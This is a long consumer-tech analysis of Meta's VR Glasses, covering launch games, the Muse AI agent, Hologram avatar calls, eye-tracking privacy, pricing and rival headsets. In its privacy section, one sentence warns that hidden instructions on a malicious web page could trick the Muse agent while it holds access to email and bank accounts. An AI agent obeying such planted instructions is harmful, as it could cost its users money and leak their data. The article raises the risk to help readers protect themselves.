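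The game may be a better fit for the glasses than its reception suggests. Ace Attorney games involve hours of reading, so sharper text and less weight on the face should help, and the narrower view matters little when the player is standing still in a courtroom. But the game doesn't require the glasses. Porkka-Kontturi's *Capcom yllättää* also lists the Quest 2, Quest 3, Quest 3S and Quest Pro. The Quest 2 has no eye tracking, so the game's main controls can't depend on it.

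Many fans had hoped for a seventh main game. Porkka-Kontturi describes them as surprised and disappointed, and GamesRadar+'s *As the agonizing wait for Ace Attorney 7 continues* calls VR "a format no one asked for" in its headline. These complaints are mostly about what Capcom chose to make and don't indicate whether the game will be good. So far, Capcom and Meta have shown a 32-second trailer and given a release date of 2027, so people who buy the glasses in spring can't count on playing it right away.

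### Beat Saber without the sabers

Beat Saber is a much harder test. In the usual version, blocks fly towards the player in time with music, and the player slices each one in the right direction with one of two glowing swords. Difficult songs send several blocks a second. *Beat Saber's Biggest Update Ever Arrives Spring 2027* (Johnson, 2026) reports that only a few years ago, hand tracking was too inaccurate to keep up with such rapid movements.

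Beat Saber's new Flux mode removes the swords. The player slices some notes with a beam that stretches between their hands, called the Flux Tether, and punches others. Successful punches build up energy, which the player can release for extra points by squeezing both fists while slicing. Flux will launch with 35 songs from the game's existing catalogue, and the developer, Beat Games, plans to add more.

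This looks like a sensible way to design around the limits of the cameras. If the system misjudges the angle of the wrist by five degrees, the tip of a metre-long virtual sword will be about nine centimetres out of place, enough to miss a block. The tether instead depends on the positions of the two hands. If the system misplaces each hand by one centimetre, no point on the beam between them is off by more than one centimetre.

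Music also helps because each note has a set time, so the game can allow for a small, steady delay when it scores a hit. That is much harder in a boxing match against another person, whose next move isn't set in advance.

Sutrich played Flux for Android Central and compared it with Synth Riders, another rhythm game in which players follow notes with their hands. He describes Flux as hand-tracking-only, but Johnson reports that it will also support Touch controllers. Pero also enjoyed Beat Saber on the glasses but admitted that he isn't very good at it. A skilled player's test would reveal more about the tracking, because beginners can't easily tell a tracking error from their own mistake.

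The spring update will also make the rest of Beat Saber playable by hand, including the ordinary sword modes. Johnson points out that it would have looked bad for such an important game to be unplayable on the new device. Sword modes may still have the wrist-angle problem that Flux avoids. A good review would have an experienced player play the same difficult song on the glasses, first with bare hands and then with controllers, and compare the misses.

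### The rest of the announced games

Only some of the announced games have a spring date. The table lists the dates UploadVR reported. All of these games are also coming to Quest.

| Game | What the player does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Beat Saber: Flux | slices and punches notes in time with music | spring 2027 |
| Dragon Grove | solves 3D matching puzzles with a pet dragon | spring 2027 |
| Ace Attorney: Dual Destinies VR | investigates crimes and argues in court | 2027 |
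| Tetris Effect: Mixed Realities | plays Tetris by hand in the real room | 2027 |
| Two Point Hospital | builds and runs a hospital | none given |
| Story of Seasons: Your Wonderful Life | runs a farm | none given |
| Cardmada | fights pirate battles with cards | none given |
| Dice Throne Digital | plays a tabletop game of cards and dice | none given |

Dragon Grove comes from Schell Games, an experienced VR studio. Johnson (2026) reports in *Dragon Grove Is A Cozy Free-To-Play 3D Puzzler* that the game will be free, with in-app purchases such as hats and power-ups for the dragon. That makes it an easy first game for a new owner to try.

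Tetris Effect: Mixed Realities uses the passthrough cameras and the shape of the player's room, and transforms the room with lighting and visual effects (Tocchio, 2026, *Tetris Effect*). Tetris normally requires exact button presses, and at high speeds a single misread gesture can ruin a stack. How well the game works with hand gestures may depend on how fast the designers let the pieces fall.

Two Point Hospital is an existing management game in which players place rooms, hire staff and cure strange diseases. Picking up and placing rooms suits hand control, and a short delay would seldom matter.

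The fitness app Supernatural should also be ready on launch day. Meta used to own it, and it was due to relaunch under independent owners this autumn. Supernatural and Flux are among the few announced titles that will make players move quickly.

### Why so many of the new games are slow

Most of the new games involve puzzles, cards, management or conversation. Someone could play them sitting down, and many would fit on a virtual table. This probably reflects the device's limits. A small game board stays within the field of view, the player's hands stay in front of the cameras, and the player doesn't need a thumbstick to move around.

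The intended audience is another explanation for the short list. Android Central reports that Meta is aiming the glasses at adults, whereas the Quest became most popular with children and teenagers. Adults who want half an hour of Tetris after work may prefer it to a shooter, regardless of what the hardware can do. Games may also not have been Meta's priority at Connect. The trade magazine GamesMarket noted in *Meta Connect 2026* that new VR content was not the main focus.

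Players can reply that the new games only add to the Quest library, which already has plenty of shooters and adventures. Developers are still making them, and Tocchio's list includes an October Quest 3 playtest of PAYDAY: Aces High, a shooter for groups of friends. Someone who owns Touch Plus controllers could play such games on the glasses with a sharper picture and far less weight on the head.

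Tocchio makes roughly this case in a later version of *Every New Game & Update Announced For Meta VR Glasses*. He agrees that the weight of headsets has held VR back, and thinks their looks have too. He also calls the missing controllers "a bummer" and describes the device as a mix of promise and "obvious compromise".

The library serves owners well for the first year or two, but it does less to secure later games. Developers usually design for equipment they know every customer has. Every Quest 3 buyer gets controllers, so a studio can build a game around them. If the glasses sell well and most owners never buy controllers, a studio that wants to reach them will have to make its next game work without controllers. Valve's Steam Frame relies on controllers and has no hand tracking, so a game for both devices would need two sets of controls.

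## The Muse assistant, Hologram calls and personal data

Meta is putting an AI assistant into the operating system, so wearers can also speak to the glasses. None of the six activities in Pero's demonstration involved the assistant, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from announcements. At Connect, Zuckerberg called Muse, Meta's new AI agent, "the centerpiece of our vision", according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), which retells a report by the newsletter Platformer.

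### Meta AI and Muse

Reports about the glasses mention two assistants, Meta AI and Muse. Gizchina says Meta AI, which Meta already offers on its camera glasses and Quest headsets, can open apps, play content, change the workspace and answer questions on the new device. Zuckerberg said Meta would integrate Muse into the operating system of its VR products, but Platformer's account gives no date, so it is unclear whether the glasses will ship with Muse.

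Unlike an ordinary voice assistant, Muse is an agent, which can take actions as well as give answers (Heaney, 2026, *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent*). Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, on phones and the web. It uses an AI model called Muse Spark and works on a private virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with its own web browser, files and command line. It can write and run code, hand parts of a job to other agents and schedule tasks for later.

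If someone asks Muse to book a table for Friday, it could check their calendar, open the restaurant's site in its own browser and fill in the form. This happens in a data centre, so the job continues after the person closes the app, and Muse doesn't need access to the windows open in the glasses. To open a film or move a virtual monitor, Muse would need access to the software on the puck, which it would get only through the integration Zuckerberg promised.

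Gizchina's description does not specify whether the assistant can see the room through the passthrough cameras or read what is on the virtual screens. It seems likely that it can see the room, because Meta gave the Quest 3 an experimental feature in 2024 that answers questions about the passthrough view. Reading the screens is harder because streaming apps often block screenshots to prevent copying, so an assistant that relied on screenshots might be unable to identify an actor in a film.

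Muse needs an internet connection, so a passenger on a plane without Wi-Fi could not give it new instructions, although a job started before take-off would continue. Questions to Meta AI probably need a connection too. The puck could handle a simple command such as "pause" by itself, but Gizchina doesn't specify whether it will.

Several other features belong to Meta's camera glasses and may not come to the VR Glasses. In June, Meta (2026) announced walking directions and 14 more languages for live translation on the camera glasses. Walking directions would be of little use on the VR Glasses, which are opaque and worn sitting down. Siddiqui (2026), in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant*, reports that the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong found Meta testing Muse as the default assistant on the camera glasses. Possible additions include song identification, links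 to fitness apps and a wallet that Muse could use to pay for things.

### Why Meta wants an agent in a wearable

Zuckerberg argued at Connect that everyone will soon have an agent that "understands your goals" and works around the clock, according to Herrera. Takahashi describes the other half of the plan as devices that let people reach their agents anywhere. A phone's camera is blocked while it is in a pocket, and its owner has to take it out to type a request. Meta (2025) had already argued that only glasses let an AI see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears throughout the day.

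This is a good argument for camera glasses but a weak one for the VR Glasses. Meta doesn't intend people to wear them all day, and someone watching a film on the sofa gives an agent little to observe. Meta also sells a cheaper device for the purpose, the Muse Charm, from $299. It is a handheld gadget with a screen and a voice mode, small enough for a keychain, and Meta calls it "the first device made for Muse".

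The assistant also seems secondary in Meta's marketing of the glasses. Meta left it out of the slogan, and Herrera describes a device for films, spatial computing and games. Muse is free on a phone, so nobody has to buy the $1,300 glasses to use it. An agent that can write code also adds little for viewers who mostly need playback controls.

Voice control could matter more for work. Asking Muse to find a document and open it on a large virtual screen would save the wearer from using the virtual keyboard or picking up a phone. Nobody has shown this on the glasses yet, and speaking commands in an open office would be unpleasant.

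The assistant is Meta's top priority. Zuckerberg admitted he had expected VR and the metaverse, Meta's vision of shared virtual worlds, to reach a mass market before AI did. He now thinks AI "will be much bigger and more important". Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion this year on data centres and other capital projects, while Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses, has lost more than $85 billion since 2021. Parekh (2026), writing in the industry newsletter *AI*, thought Muse was the real story of Connect and the smart glasses were still a "Science Project".

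Muse's early popularity gives this view some support. It reached the top of Apple's US App Store, and Zuckerberg said "millions" had tried it. The technology site The Information put its first-week users at more than 500,000. Both figures can be right, since they cover different periods, but neither measures how many people kept using it or would want it in a headset.

### How a Hologram call works

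Video calls are awkward in VR because no camera films the caller's whole face, and the device covers the eyes. Meta currently shows callers as cartoon avatars. Hologram replaces these with realistic ones, much like the Personas on Apple's Vision Pro.

The technology comes from Meta's Codec Avatars research project. According to Meta's *Codec Avatars*, the lab has worked on lifelike avatars since 2015 and aims to make remote company "indistinguishable from reality". A codec compresses information at one end and rebuilds it at the other. Here, software turns a person's expression into a short string of numbers, and a model of that person's face turns the numbers back into a picture. Early versions needed a studio with more than a hundred cameras to build the model.

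Before a Hologram call on the VR Glasses, users scan themselves. According to *Meta's Unnerving Holograms Might Just Break Your Brain* (Pero, 2026), a Meta representative said a full-body scan takes several minutes with a phone camera, and Pero got the sense that Meta was still working out the process. During the call, the glasses track the wearer's face and movements, and the software animates the avatar to match. The software also uses the wearer's voice, which presumably helps with parts of the face the cameras can't see well.

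If the other person is on a phone, they get an ordinary flat WhatsApp video call with the avatar in it. If both people have the glasses, they first see each other in a 3D window, according to *Hologram* (Heaney, 2026). They can also see each other at life size, standing in the room, with sound coming from where the other person appears to be.

At launch, the life-size version will be what Heaney calls a "2.5D" video. The person appears to have depth, but the video shows them only from the front. A viewer who stands 1.5 metres from a real person and steps half a metre to the side sees them from an angle of about 18 degrees, which the Hologram cannot show. This probably explains why Pero found that the figure turned to follow him, like a character in an early PlayStation game, and why he advises against moving around much. Meta says it will develop Hologram into full 3D and then make it the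 standard avatar on its VR devices.

The narrow field of view affects calls too. A standing wearer whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor, looking straight ahead, would need to be about 2.5 metres from a life-size person to see their feet. At 1.5 metres, the picture would end just above the knees, with the real floor visible below it.

### How convincing the avatars are

Wearing the glasses, Pero spoke to a Meta employee's Hologram and almost felt that someone was in the room. But he found the image rather low in resolution and too brightly lit for its surroundings, and he disagreed with Meta that it was photorealistic. The headline of Sutrich (2026), *Meta's new holograms make Star Wars tech look old school*, is more favorable.

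It is uncertain how much of this will be ready in spring. Heaney reports that the full-body version will launch with the glasses. Pero heard that Holograms would be available on launch day but was unsure whether they would be full-body. Heaney also reports that the Quest 3 will eventually get Holograms. That headset has no face or eye tracking, so the software will have to estimate more of the user's expression.

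A simpler version for the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses was due in the United States this autumn. It shows only the caller's head and shoulders. An AI model on Meta's servers generates the video, including every facial expression, from the caller's voice, so a caller could appear to smile without smiling. Face tracking should reduce that risk on the VR Glasses. When a Meta employee called Heaney this way, he assumed for the first few seconds that he was watching video from a phone's selfie camera.

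Both journalists noticed more faults in their own Ray-Ban Display avatars. Pero's avatar had a slightly wrong smile and eyes that were too wide. The avatars they found convincing were of Meta employees they hardly knew. Meta promotes Hologram for calls with family, so a call to a close relative would be a better test.

### What the glasses can sense

The features described so far require a lot of information about the wearer and their home.

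| What the device senses | Why it needs this | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | menus and foveated rendering | what holds the wearer's attention |
| Facial expressions | Hologram calls | reactions to a film or an advertisement |
| Head and hand movements | tracking, gestures and typing | identity, or a tremor |
| The room | passthrough and virtual screens | possessions, and other people present |
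| Voice | commands and calls | identity, mood and nearby conversations |

Gaze is unusually revealing because people control it only partly. In the 2020 review *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?*, Jacob Kröger, Otto Lutz and Florian Müller gathered studies linking eye-tracking data to traits including age, personality, drug use, fears and sexual preferences. In many of these studies, researchers chose what people looked at in a laboratory, so a headset maker could not reliably infer all of this from someone browsing a menu. But a company that also controls what appears on the screen can get closer to those conditions than most companies can.

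Movement can identify people even without pictures of them. In 2023, Vivek Nair and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained software on recordings of more than 55,000 Beat Saber players. The software identified the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of head and hand movements. This shows that removing someone's name from motion data doesn't make it anonymous, although the task was easier because the players were all doing the same activity.

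Realistic avatars can also leak information to other callers. In 2024, researchers demonstrated an attack called GAZEploit on the Vision Pro, whose users can type by looking at keys. The eyes of a caller's avatar, or Persona, moved as the caller typed, and the researchers could often work out the text from the video. Apple responded by pausing the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is open. People type on Meta's desk keyboard with their fingers, but many look at the keys they press, so Hologram may need similar protection.

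### What Meta does with the data

Meta addressed some of these concerns in 2022, when it released the Quest Pro, its first headset with eye and face tracking. Eye tracking was off by default. The company said the headset processed eye images on the device and then deleted them, and that apps needed permission to receive gaze data. The VR Glasses may have different terms, so buyers should check them before setup. The glasses contain no processor, so an equivalent promise about eye images would have to cover the puck.

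Deleting the images is worthwhile, but it doesn't address the researchers' main point, because most of the inferences in the 2020 review depend on where someone looks and for how long, and that information remains. Apple has a stricter rule for the Vision Pro, under which apps receive what the wearer selects but not what they looked at beforehand.

Advertising is an obvious worry because Meta earns nearly all its money from it. In 2022, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the Financial Times that eye tracking could help show whether people engage with an advertisement. He was describing a possible use, and his remark doesn't show that Meta uses gaze data this way.

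In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. It said it would exclude sensitive subjects such as health and religion. Meta also stores voice recordings from its camera glasses by default and may use them to improve its AI, although users can delete them. These rules may not all apply to Muse on the VR Glasses, so anyone planning to use it there may want to check.

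Muse may hold more sensitive information than the sensors collect. Users can connect it to their email, calendar and bank accounts so that it can fill in forms and pay bills. A mistake could then cost them money, and a malicious web page might contain hidden instructions meant to trick Muse. People can avoid most of this risk by connecting only the accounts needed for a task.

WhatsApp normally encrypts calls so that only the participants can hear them, but the Ray-Ban Display version of Hologram needs Meta's servers to process the caller's voice. Meta has built a system for WhatsApp's AI features that it says hides such data even from the company. Users may want to check whether Hologram uses this system, and whether the VR Glasses also send face data to a server. Pero was uneasy about giving Meta his likeness, and linked to coverage of a Texas lawsuit over Meta's use of facial recognition.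 Meta settled that case in 2024 for $1.4 billion.

Wearers can avoid making a Hologram or using Muse, but eye tracking is harder to give up. It was an extra on the Quest Pro, whereas the VR Glasses use it to control menus and save computing power. Wearers who switch it off, if Meta allows that, may need controllers to navigate menus and may see less detail in games.

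## Price, rivals and the future of the Quest

The glasses cost more than twice as much as a Quest 3, and anyone who wants to play Quest games on them may also have to buy controllers and extra storage.

### What the full kit costs

Meta sells its Touch Plus controllers for about $75 each, or $150 for a pair. When Meta raised its headset prices in April 2026, it left accessory prices unchanged, as Westphal (2026) reported in *Meta Quest*. The light blockers and prescription inserts have no known price yet, so the table uses estimates guided by the prices of inserts for other headsets. Inserts for the Quest 3 start at about $50, and Apple charges about $150 for the Vision Pro's.

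| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, puck and cable | $1,300 | Meta's price |
| Two Touch Plus controllers | $150 | Meta's price for Quest owners |
| Prescription inserts | $50–150 | estimate |
| Light blockers | $0–50 | estimate; they may be in the box |
| 512GB microSD card | $60–120 | estimate; flash memory prices are rising |
| Total | $1,560–1,770 | before sales tax |

Sales tax at 8% would add another $125 to $140.

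Few people need everything on the list. The price is $1,300 for a Quest 3 owner with good eyesight, who can reuse the old controllers, and for someone who only wants to watch films. A newcomer who wants the Quest's games needs the controllers and probably the card, which raises the price to more than two and a half times that of a Quest 3.

Whether the glasses are good value depends mostly on how often the owner wears them. Someone who uses a $600 Quest 3 for two hours a month over three years pays about $8 an hour. With the same use, the glasses cost $18 an hour, but that falls to about $4 if the owner watches a two-hour film in them every week. At list prices, the owner has to use the glasses about 2.2 times as much as a Quest 3 to match its hourly cost. That seems possible if people avoid headsets because of their weight, as Jewiss believes, but unlikely if they run out of things to do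 in VR.

### The main rivals

The Quest 3 and Steam Frame prices below come from Heaney, the Vision Pro's from Herrera, and the Xreal Aura's list price from Simons (2026), *XREAL's first Android XR glasses*. The price of Samsung's Galaxy XR is from its October 2025 launch and may have changed. Apple doesn't publish the Vision Pro's field of view, so that figure is an outside estimate.

| Device | US price | On the head | Field of view | Where the computer sits | Main use |
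|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | $1,300 | about 100 g | 70° × 66° | puck | films, sport, work |
| Quest 3 | $600 | 515 g | 110° × 96° | headset | games |
| Vision Pro | about $3,700 | 750–800 g | about 100° wide | headset, with the battery in a pocket | films, Mac work |
| Galaxy XR | $1,800 at launch | 545 g | 109° × 100° | headset, with the battery in a pocket | films, Android apps |
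| Steam Frame | $1,059 | 440 g | 110° × 110° | headset, or a PC that streams to it | PC games |
| Xreal Aura | $1,279 | under 95 g | 70° diagonal | mostly in a puck | portable screen, Android apps |

The glasses are about a third of the price of Apple's Vision Pro, which may not be much of a rival by spring. Herrera notes that Apple had no news about the headset at its September event. According to Skarredghost, Apple had wanted the Vision Pro to replace a Mac or a television, which is close to what Meta now promises for its glasses.

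For someone who mainly plays games, the Steam Frame and Quest 3 are better value. The Quest 3S costs $350 and runs the same games, but has older lenses and a lower resolution.

The Aura, the closest match to Meta's glasses, costs $20 less and has twice the storage. Sood (2026), in *XREAL Aura brings Android XR and Gemini to your eyes*, reported a launch offer of $1,099 and deliveries from mid-November, months before Meta's. The Aura runs ordinary Android apps from Google Play and more than 150 apps made for this kind of device, but it does not run Quest games. Subscribers to the NBA's League Pass can watch three games at once on it.

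Meta and Xreal both advertise 70 degrees, but Meta's figure is the width of the picture and Xreal's is the diagonal. If the Aura's picture has the usual 16:10 shape, it is about 61° wide and 41° high, and covers 56% as much of the view as Meta's. It would also be slightly less sharp, averaging about 31 pixels per degree compared with 34.5. Meta's glasses offer a much larger picture for $20 more, but a buyer who wants to see the room clearly may prefer the Aura.

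### Transparent lenses or cameras

In glasses like the Aura, a small display in the frame sends an image into the lens, where a partly reflective surface directs it towards the eye. Light from the room passes through the same surface, so the wearer sees a coffee cup at its natural sharpness, with no delay, and focuses on it at its real distance. Someone wearing Meta's glasses usually sees the cup through their cameras.

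This kind of optics can only add light, so the wearer sees the room through any black pixel. If the wall behind a virtual cinema screen has a brightness of 100 nits and the lens lets through a fifth of that, black areas of the film will look 20 nits bright. If the film's white areas add 200 nits, they will reach 220 nits, and the contrast will be only 11 to 1.

Xreal improves contrast with electrochromic dimming, which uses a voltage to darken the lens. If the lens let through only 1% of the room's light, the contrast in this example would rise to about 200 to 1. But dimming darkens the whole room, not just the wall behind the movie, so the wearer loses some of the view that makes transparent lenses attractive. Meta's displays are opaque, so they don't need dimming.

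Virtual objects are also harder to keep in place on transparent lenses. If the wearer turns at 100 degrees a second and the picture is 10 milliseconds late, a virtual monitor two metres away will be 3.5 centimetres out of place against the real wall. With passthrough, the software can delay the camera video and the monitor by the same amount, so they stay aligned, but the wearer then sees everything late, including their own hands. The Aura keeps one of its chips, the X1S, in the glasses to handle some of the display processing, presumably to shorten the delay.

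The Aura's approach seems better for work at a real desk because the keyboard, papers and colleagues look normal. Meta's approach is better for films and for anything that has to cover up the room.

### Did the low weight force a narrow view?

A light headset can have a wide field of view, as the Bigscreen Beyond 2 does. Bigscreen says it weighs 107 grams and has a field of view of about 108° by 96°. That covers about twice as much of the wearer's surroundings as Meta's glasses do.

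Bigscreen manages this with similar displays. Each has 2,560 by 2,560 pixels, only 19% more than Meta's, but spreads them over a much wider angle, for an average of about 24 pixels per degree. Meta could have done the same, but text would have been much less sharp.

To match the Quest 3's field of view at their present sharpness, the glasses would need about 12.6 million pixels per eye instead of 5.5 million, and the puck would have to render them on battery power. A gaming PC doesn't have this problem because its graphics card can draw several hundred watts from a wall outlet.

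The comparison is still a little unfair to Meta. The Beyond 2 has no cameras for passthrough, and its 107-gram weight excludes the strap. It also sits tight against the face on a cushion, which keeps the eyes close to the lenses. Meta's nose pads and open sides make a wide view harder to achieve. The narrow view therefore comes from Meta's combined choice of sharp text, a view of the room, a pocket computer and no strap. Players who would give up sharp text and a view of the room have a point when they say Meta could have built a different device for them.

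Buyers would not save much money with Bigscreen's headset. It cost $1,019 when Bigscreen announced it in 2025, not including controllers, tracking stations or the PC it needs.

### How memory prices affect the glasses

Chip makers have shifted production towards memory for AI data centres, which leaves less for phones, consoles and headsets. Meta blamed this shortage when it raised Quest prices on 19 April. Westphal reports that in Europe the Quest 3 went from €550 to €620, and both versions of the Quest 3S went up by €30.

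In the United States, the price of the Quest 3 rose from $500 to $600. It was still $599 in June, when Robertson (2026) wrote *With Steam Frame arriving this summer, Meta is running out of time*. The price of the Quest 3S rose by $50, and Hector (2026), in *I don’t care if my favorite Amazon Prime Day VR deal isn’t*, pointed out that a $50 discount in Amazon's June sale only cancelled the increase. Even so, Kotaku's *RAM Costs Sent Meta Quest 3S Prices Up* (2026) described the sale price of the basic model as close to Amazon's record low, so buyers who wait for a sale can still get a Quest cheaply.

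Meta does not appear to have blamed the memory shortage for the price of the glasses. The shortage probably adds something, since the puck has 12GB of working memory, compared with 8GB in the Quest 3. If each gigabyte costs Meta $10 more than before the shortage, the increase would be $120, or 9% of the price. The Quest 3's price rose by $100, which suggests that this estimate is about the right size. Without the shortage, the glasses might have cost $1,150 or $1,200, still about twice as much as a Quest 3.

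The displays probably matter more. The research firm Omdia estimated in 2024 that the Vision Pro's two micro-OLED panels cost Apple about $450. Meta's panels have half as many pixels in total and should be cheaper, but they are likely to be among the most expensive parts of the glasses.

The memory shortage may also explain the small storage, since a microSD slot lets Meta advertise a lower price and leave buyers to pay for a card. The shortage has affected competitors too. In 2025, Valve said it hoped to sell the Steam Frame for less than its older Index kit, which cost $999. In February 2026 it said the shortage was making it reconsider its prices, and it eventually priced the Frame at $1,059.

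### Is this the next Quest?

From the first day, some of the press treated the glasses as the next Quest. GamesRadar+ headlined its article *The Meta Quest 4 isn't a Meta Quest at all*. Meta has not said that the Quest line is over, and its website still sells the Quest 3 and 3S, which still get software updates.

But a successor looks some way off. On an earnings call on 21 October, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest in VR more slowly to put AI first, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). He repeated that new devices would have to be "major breakthroughs" and gave the glasses as an example. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* quotes him as saying "we are changing our approach to VR".

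In December 2025, Business Insider reported on an internal memo in which Meta's managers described early work on a new Quest for immersive games. They promised a large upgrade and better profit on each headset. The memo came before the cuts of 2026, and Meta has announced nothing about the headset since. Even if the project survives, the headset is unlikely to reach shops before 2028, given how early the work was.

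Hall (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Your Meta Quest headset might soon be retired*, that Meta is ending support for two popular models, apparently including the Quest 2. The Quest 2 cost $299 at its 2020 launch and introduced many people to VR. Its owners can now buy a Quest 3S for $350, the three-year-old Quest 3 for $600, or the glasses.

For these people, the glasses are not really a replacement, because they cost more than four times as much as the Quest 2 did, even without controllers. But they take the place in Meta's release schedule that a Quest 4 might have had.

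### What Meta can afford

Reality Labs had revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 6% from a year earlier. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the fall to lower Quest sales, partly offset by growth in AI glasses. The division lost $4.13 billion that quarter, more than nine times its revenue.

Reality Labs' total losses were nearly $88 billion by the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026), so they should now be around $92 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18 to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg says it should then move towards profit.

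These losses come from more than VR, because the division also makes camera glasses and does long-term research. Meta can bear them for a long time. Its apps, mainly Facebook and Instagram, made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the same quarter, even after a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*).

Sales of the glasses will hardly change these totals. If Meta sold a million pairs in 2027 and made $300 on each, the $300 million profit would cover 2% of that year's expected loss. The planned improvement has to come mostly from spending cuts, which have already affected VR. In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, roughly a tenth of the division, and closed three game studios: Sanzaru, Twisted Pixel and Armature, the maker of the Quest version of Resident Evil 4.

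This is a risk for buyers, because a $1,300 device needs several years of updates and new software to justify its price, and Meta is telling investors that VR is no longer its priority. But the glasses share an operating system and a game library with the Quest, so Meta can maintain them together.

### How many people might buy one

The glasses are not on sale yet, so the best evidence of demand comes from the wider VR market. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that worldwide VR headset shipments fell 12% in 2024, the third annual fall in a row. Li's remarks suggest that the Quest has not recovered since.

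Expensive headsets have sold less well. IDC, another research firm, estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 Vision Pros in 2024, the device's first year. Meta's glasses cost about a third as much and are far lighter, so they could well sell more. A reasonable guess is a few hundred thousand in the first year. Several million would be a surprise, since even the much cheaper Quest line took until early 2023 to reach about 20 million in total.

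If few people buy the glasses, studios will also have less money to make games for them. Suppose 300,000 people buy the glasses and 5% of them buy a $20 game. The studio would take in $300,000 before the store's share, enough to pay a few developers for a year. To fund anything ambitious, it would need to sell to Quest owners as well. If Meta lets the Quest decline before the glasses become popular, it will weaken the game library that helps to sell them.

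### Will a cheaper version follow?

New kinds of hardware are often expensive at first because they are made in small runs. They get cheaper as manufacturers learn to waste fewer parts and suppliers compete for larger orders. A common rule of thumb is that costs fall by about 15% each time total production doubles. At that rate, taking the glasses from $1,300 to $600 would require nearly five doublings, or about 27 times the initial output. If Meta made 200,000 pairs in the first run, it would have to make over five million in total.

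Meta could get there faster with a later model that has simpler displays, no face tracking, or a cable that plugs into the owner's phone instead of a puck. Competition should help too. The day before Connect, Heaney's site reported that the URXR One, another very light headset with a cable, had raised $1.3 million on Kickstarter.

Meta's Quest Pro is the most relevant precedent. It went on sale in October 2022 for $1,500, with pancake lenses and colour passthrough, and Meta aimed it largely at people who wanted to work in VR. Few people bought it. Meta cut the price to $1,000 after less than five months and later dropped the product, but the $500 Quest 3, released a year after the Quest Pro, also had pancake lenses and colour passthrough.

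The glasses could follow the same path, which would be good for VR but bad for their first buyers. A price cut is not certain, since the Vision Pro costs more now than it did in 2024 and memory prices could cancel out savings elsewhere. Still, unless someone has a clear use for the glasses in 2027, such as frequent long flights, it makes sense to wait at least for independent reviews and the first sale.
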